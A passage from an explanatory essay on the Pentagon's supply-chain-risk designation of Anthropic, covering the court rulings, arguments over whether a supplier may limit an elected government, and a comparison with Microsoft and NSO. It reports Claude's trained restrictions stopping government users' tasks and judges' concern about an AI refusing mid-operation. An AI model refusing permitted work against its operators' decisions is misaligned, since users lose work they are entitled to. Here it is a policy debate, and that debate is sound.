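| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic got a hearing later |

Lin found that the government had only a four-page memo to justify its measures. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Before March, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, given it a Top Secret clearance and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million, all while the two restrictions were in force. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.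 Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that she had temporarily blocked the designation in March but left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law as covering any manipulation of a product that could deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch, but Katsas answered that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his passage on free speech, which notes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout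 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it.

Katsas has a point about future versions, but his reasoning would apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse anything, and all the main ones do. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deception or subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

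The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Other parts of the government have been working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the press reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

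### Should a supplier limit an elected government?

The Pentagon argues first that the government is accountable to the public in ways that an AI company is not. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget and judges can stop an unlawful programme, but the public can't vote out Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On this view, if the law allows too much surveillance, the remedy is to change the law. If companies set the restrictions instead, the limits on American defence policy would depend on which company had the best model that year. One supplier might refuse autonomous weapons, and another might refuse to help in a war its founder disliked.

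There is also an operational argument that someone has to decide whether a particular analysis of phone records counts as "mass surveillance", and a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to do it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call in real time for an exception. A model that might refuse at a bad moment creates doubt even if its supplier never interferes. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the prospect of AI shutting down during a military operation "deeply sobering".

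Anthropic replies that declining to sell a product for a purpose is different from vetoing that purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to select and attack targets by itself. A manufacturer that knows where its product fails has good reason to say so in the contract, and the buyer may not find those failures by testing.

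On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because the law had not anticipated AI. An agency may be allowed to buy more location records than any human staff could read, and a model could use them to profile everyone in a city. In secret programmes, government lawyers also decide first what is lawful, and a court may not consider the question for years.

The Pentagon's argument is convincing as a reason to buy from another supplier. Anthropic didn't contest the Pentagon's right to do so, and Lin confirmed that right. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to stop Nvidia or Amazon from dealing with Anthropic, since that doesn't make military systems more reliable. Anthropic's argument is strongest when a supplier states a few limits before the sale and the buyer has alternatives. But the six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude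 immediately, so Anthropic's terms had more influence on policy than an ordinary refusal to sell would have had.

A private limit also gives people weak protection. Anthropic chose the two restrictions and could drop them, as it had already dropped others for defence customers. On surveillance, they covered only Americans. The argument from elections has a further gap in the Israeli case, because most of the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded can't vote in Israel. Smith wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to offer its customers. He claimed no public authority for its decision.

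### How the three cases compare

| | Microsoft | NSO | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the use came to light | Journalists with inside sources | Researchers, WhatsApp and targets' phones, and sometimes NSO | Public statements about a raid |
| Was there a breach? | Microsoft found evidence of one | Yes, in several cases | None established |
| What the supplier could inspect | Its own business records | Customers' logs, on request | Neither prompts nor risk scores |
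| How long action took | 50 days from the article | Less than nine months in the Dubai case | Anthropic cut nobody off; the customer acted first |
| Could it stop only the forbidden use? | Largely, by subscription | No; disconnecting an agency also ended its lawful investigations | No; it could only stop supplying models |

The 50-day figure understates how long Microsoft took to act, since the archive had existed for years before the article. The 50 days also gave Unit 8200 enough time to move the archive. Microsoft could have frozen the storage on the first day, but that would have meant acting against a military customer based on a newspaper report, and a mistake could have interrupted work that its terms allow.

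Like the smuggling cases that reach court, these disputes are poor evidence of how often suppliers detect misuse. One blacklisting also can't establish how governments generally treat suppliers that refuse them. Israel's defence ministry lost access to some Microsoft services but kept buying others from the company.

The cases show that a lawful, fully identified customer can use a service in a forbidden way for years without the supplier finding out. Model providers would probably get less help from outside investigators than NSO's critics did. Pegasus can leave traces on a target's phone, which Citizen Lab can examine. But if an agency asks Claude to summarise a woman's public posts and guess where she lives, this leaves no trace on her phone, and she or a journalist would need a source inside the agency or its contractor to find out.

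A provider that hears a rumour about such use can still ask the contractor. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation that followed its dispute has lost it billions of dollars in business. Even if that figure is too high, other providers now have a reason to hesitate to ask.
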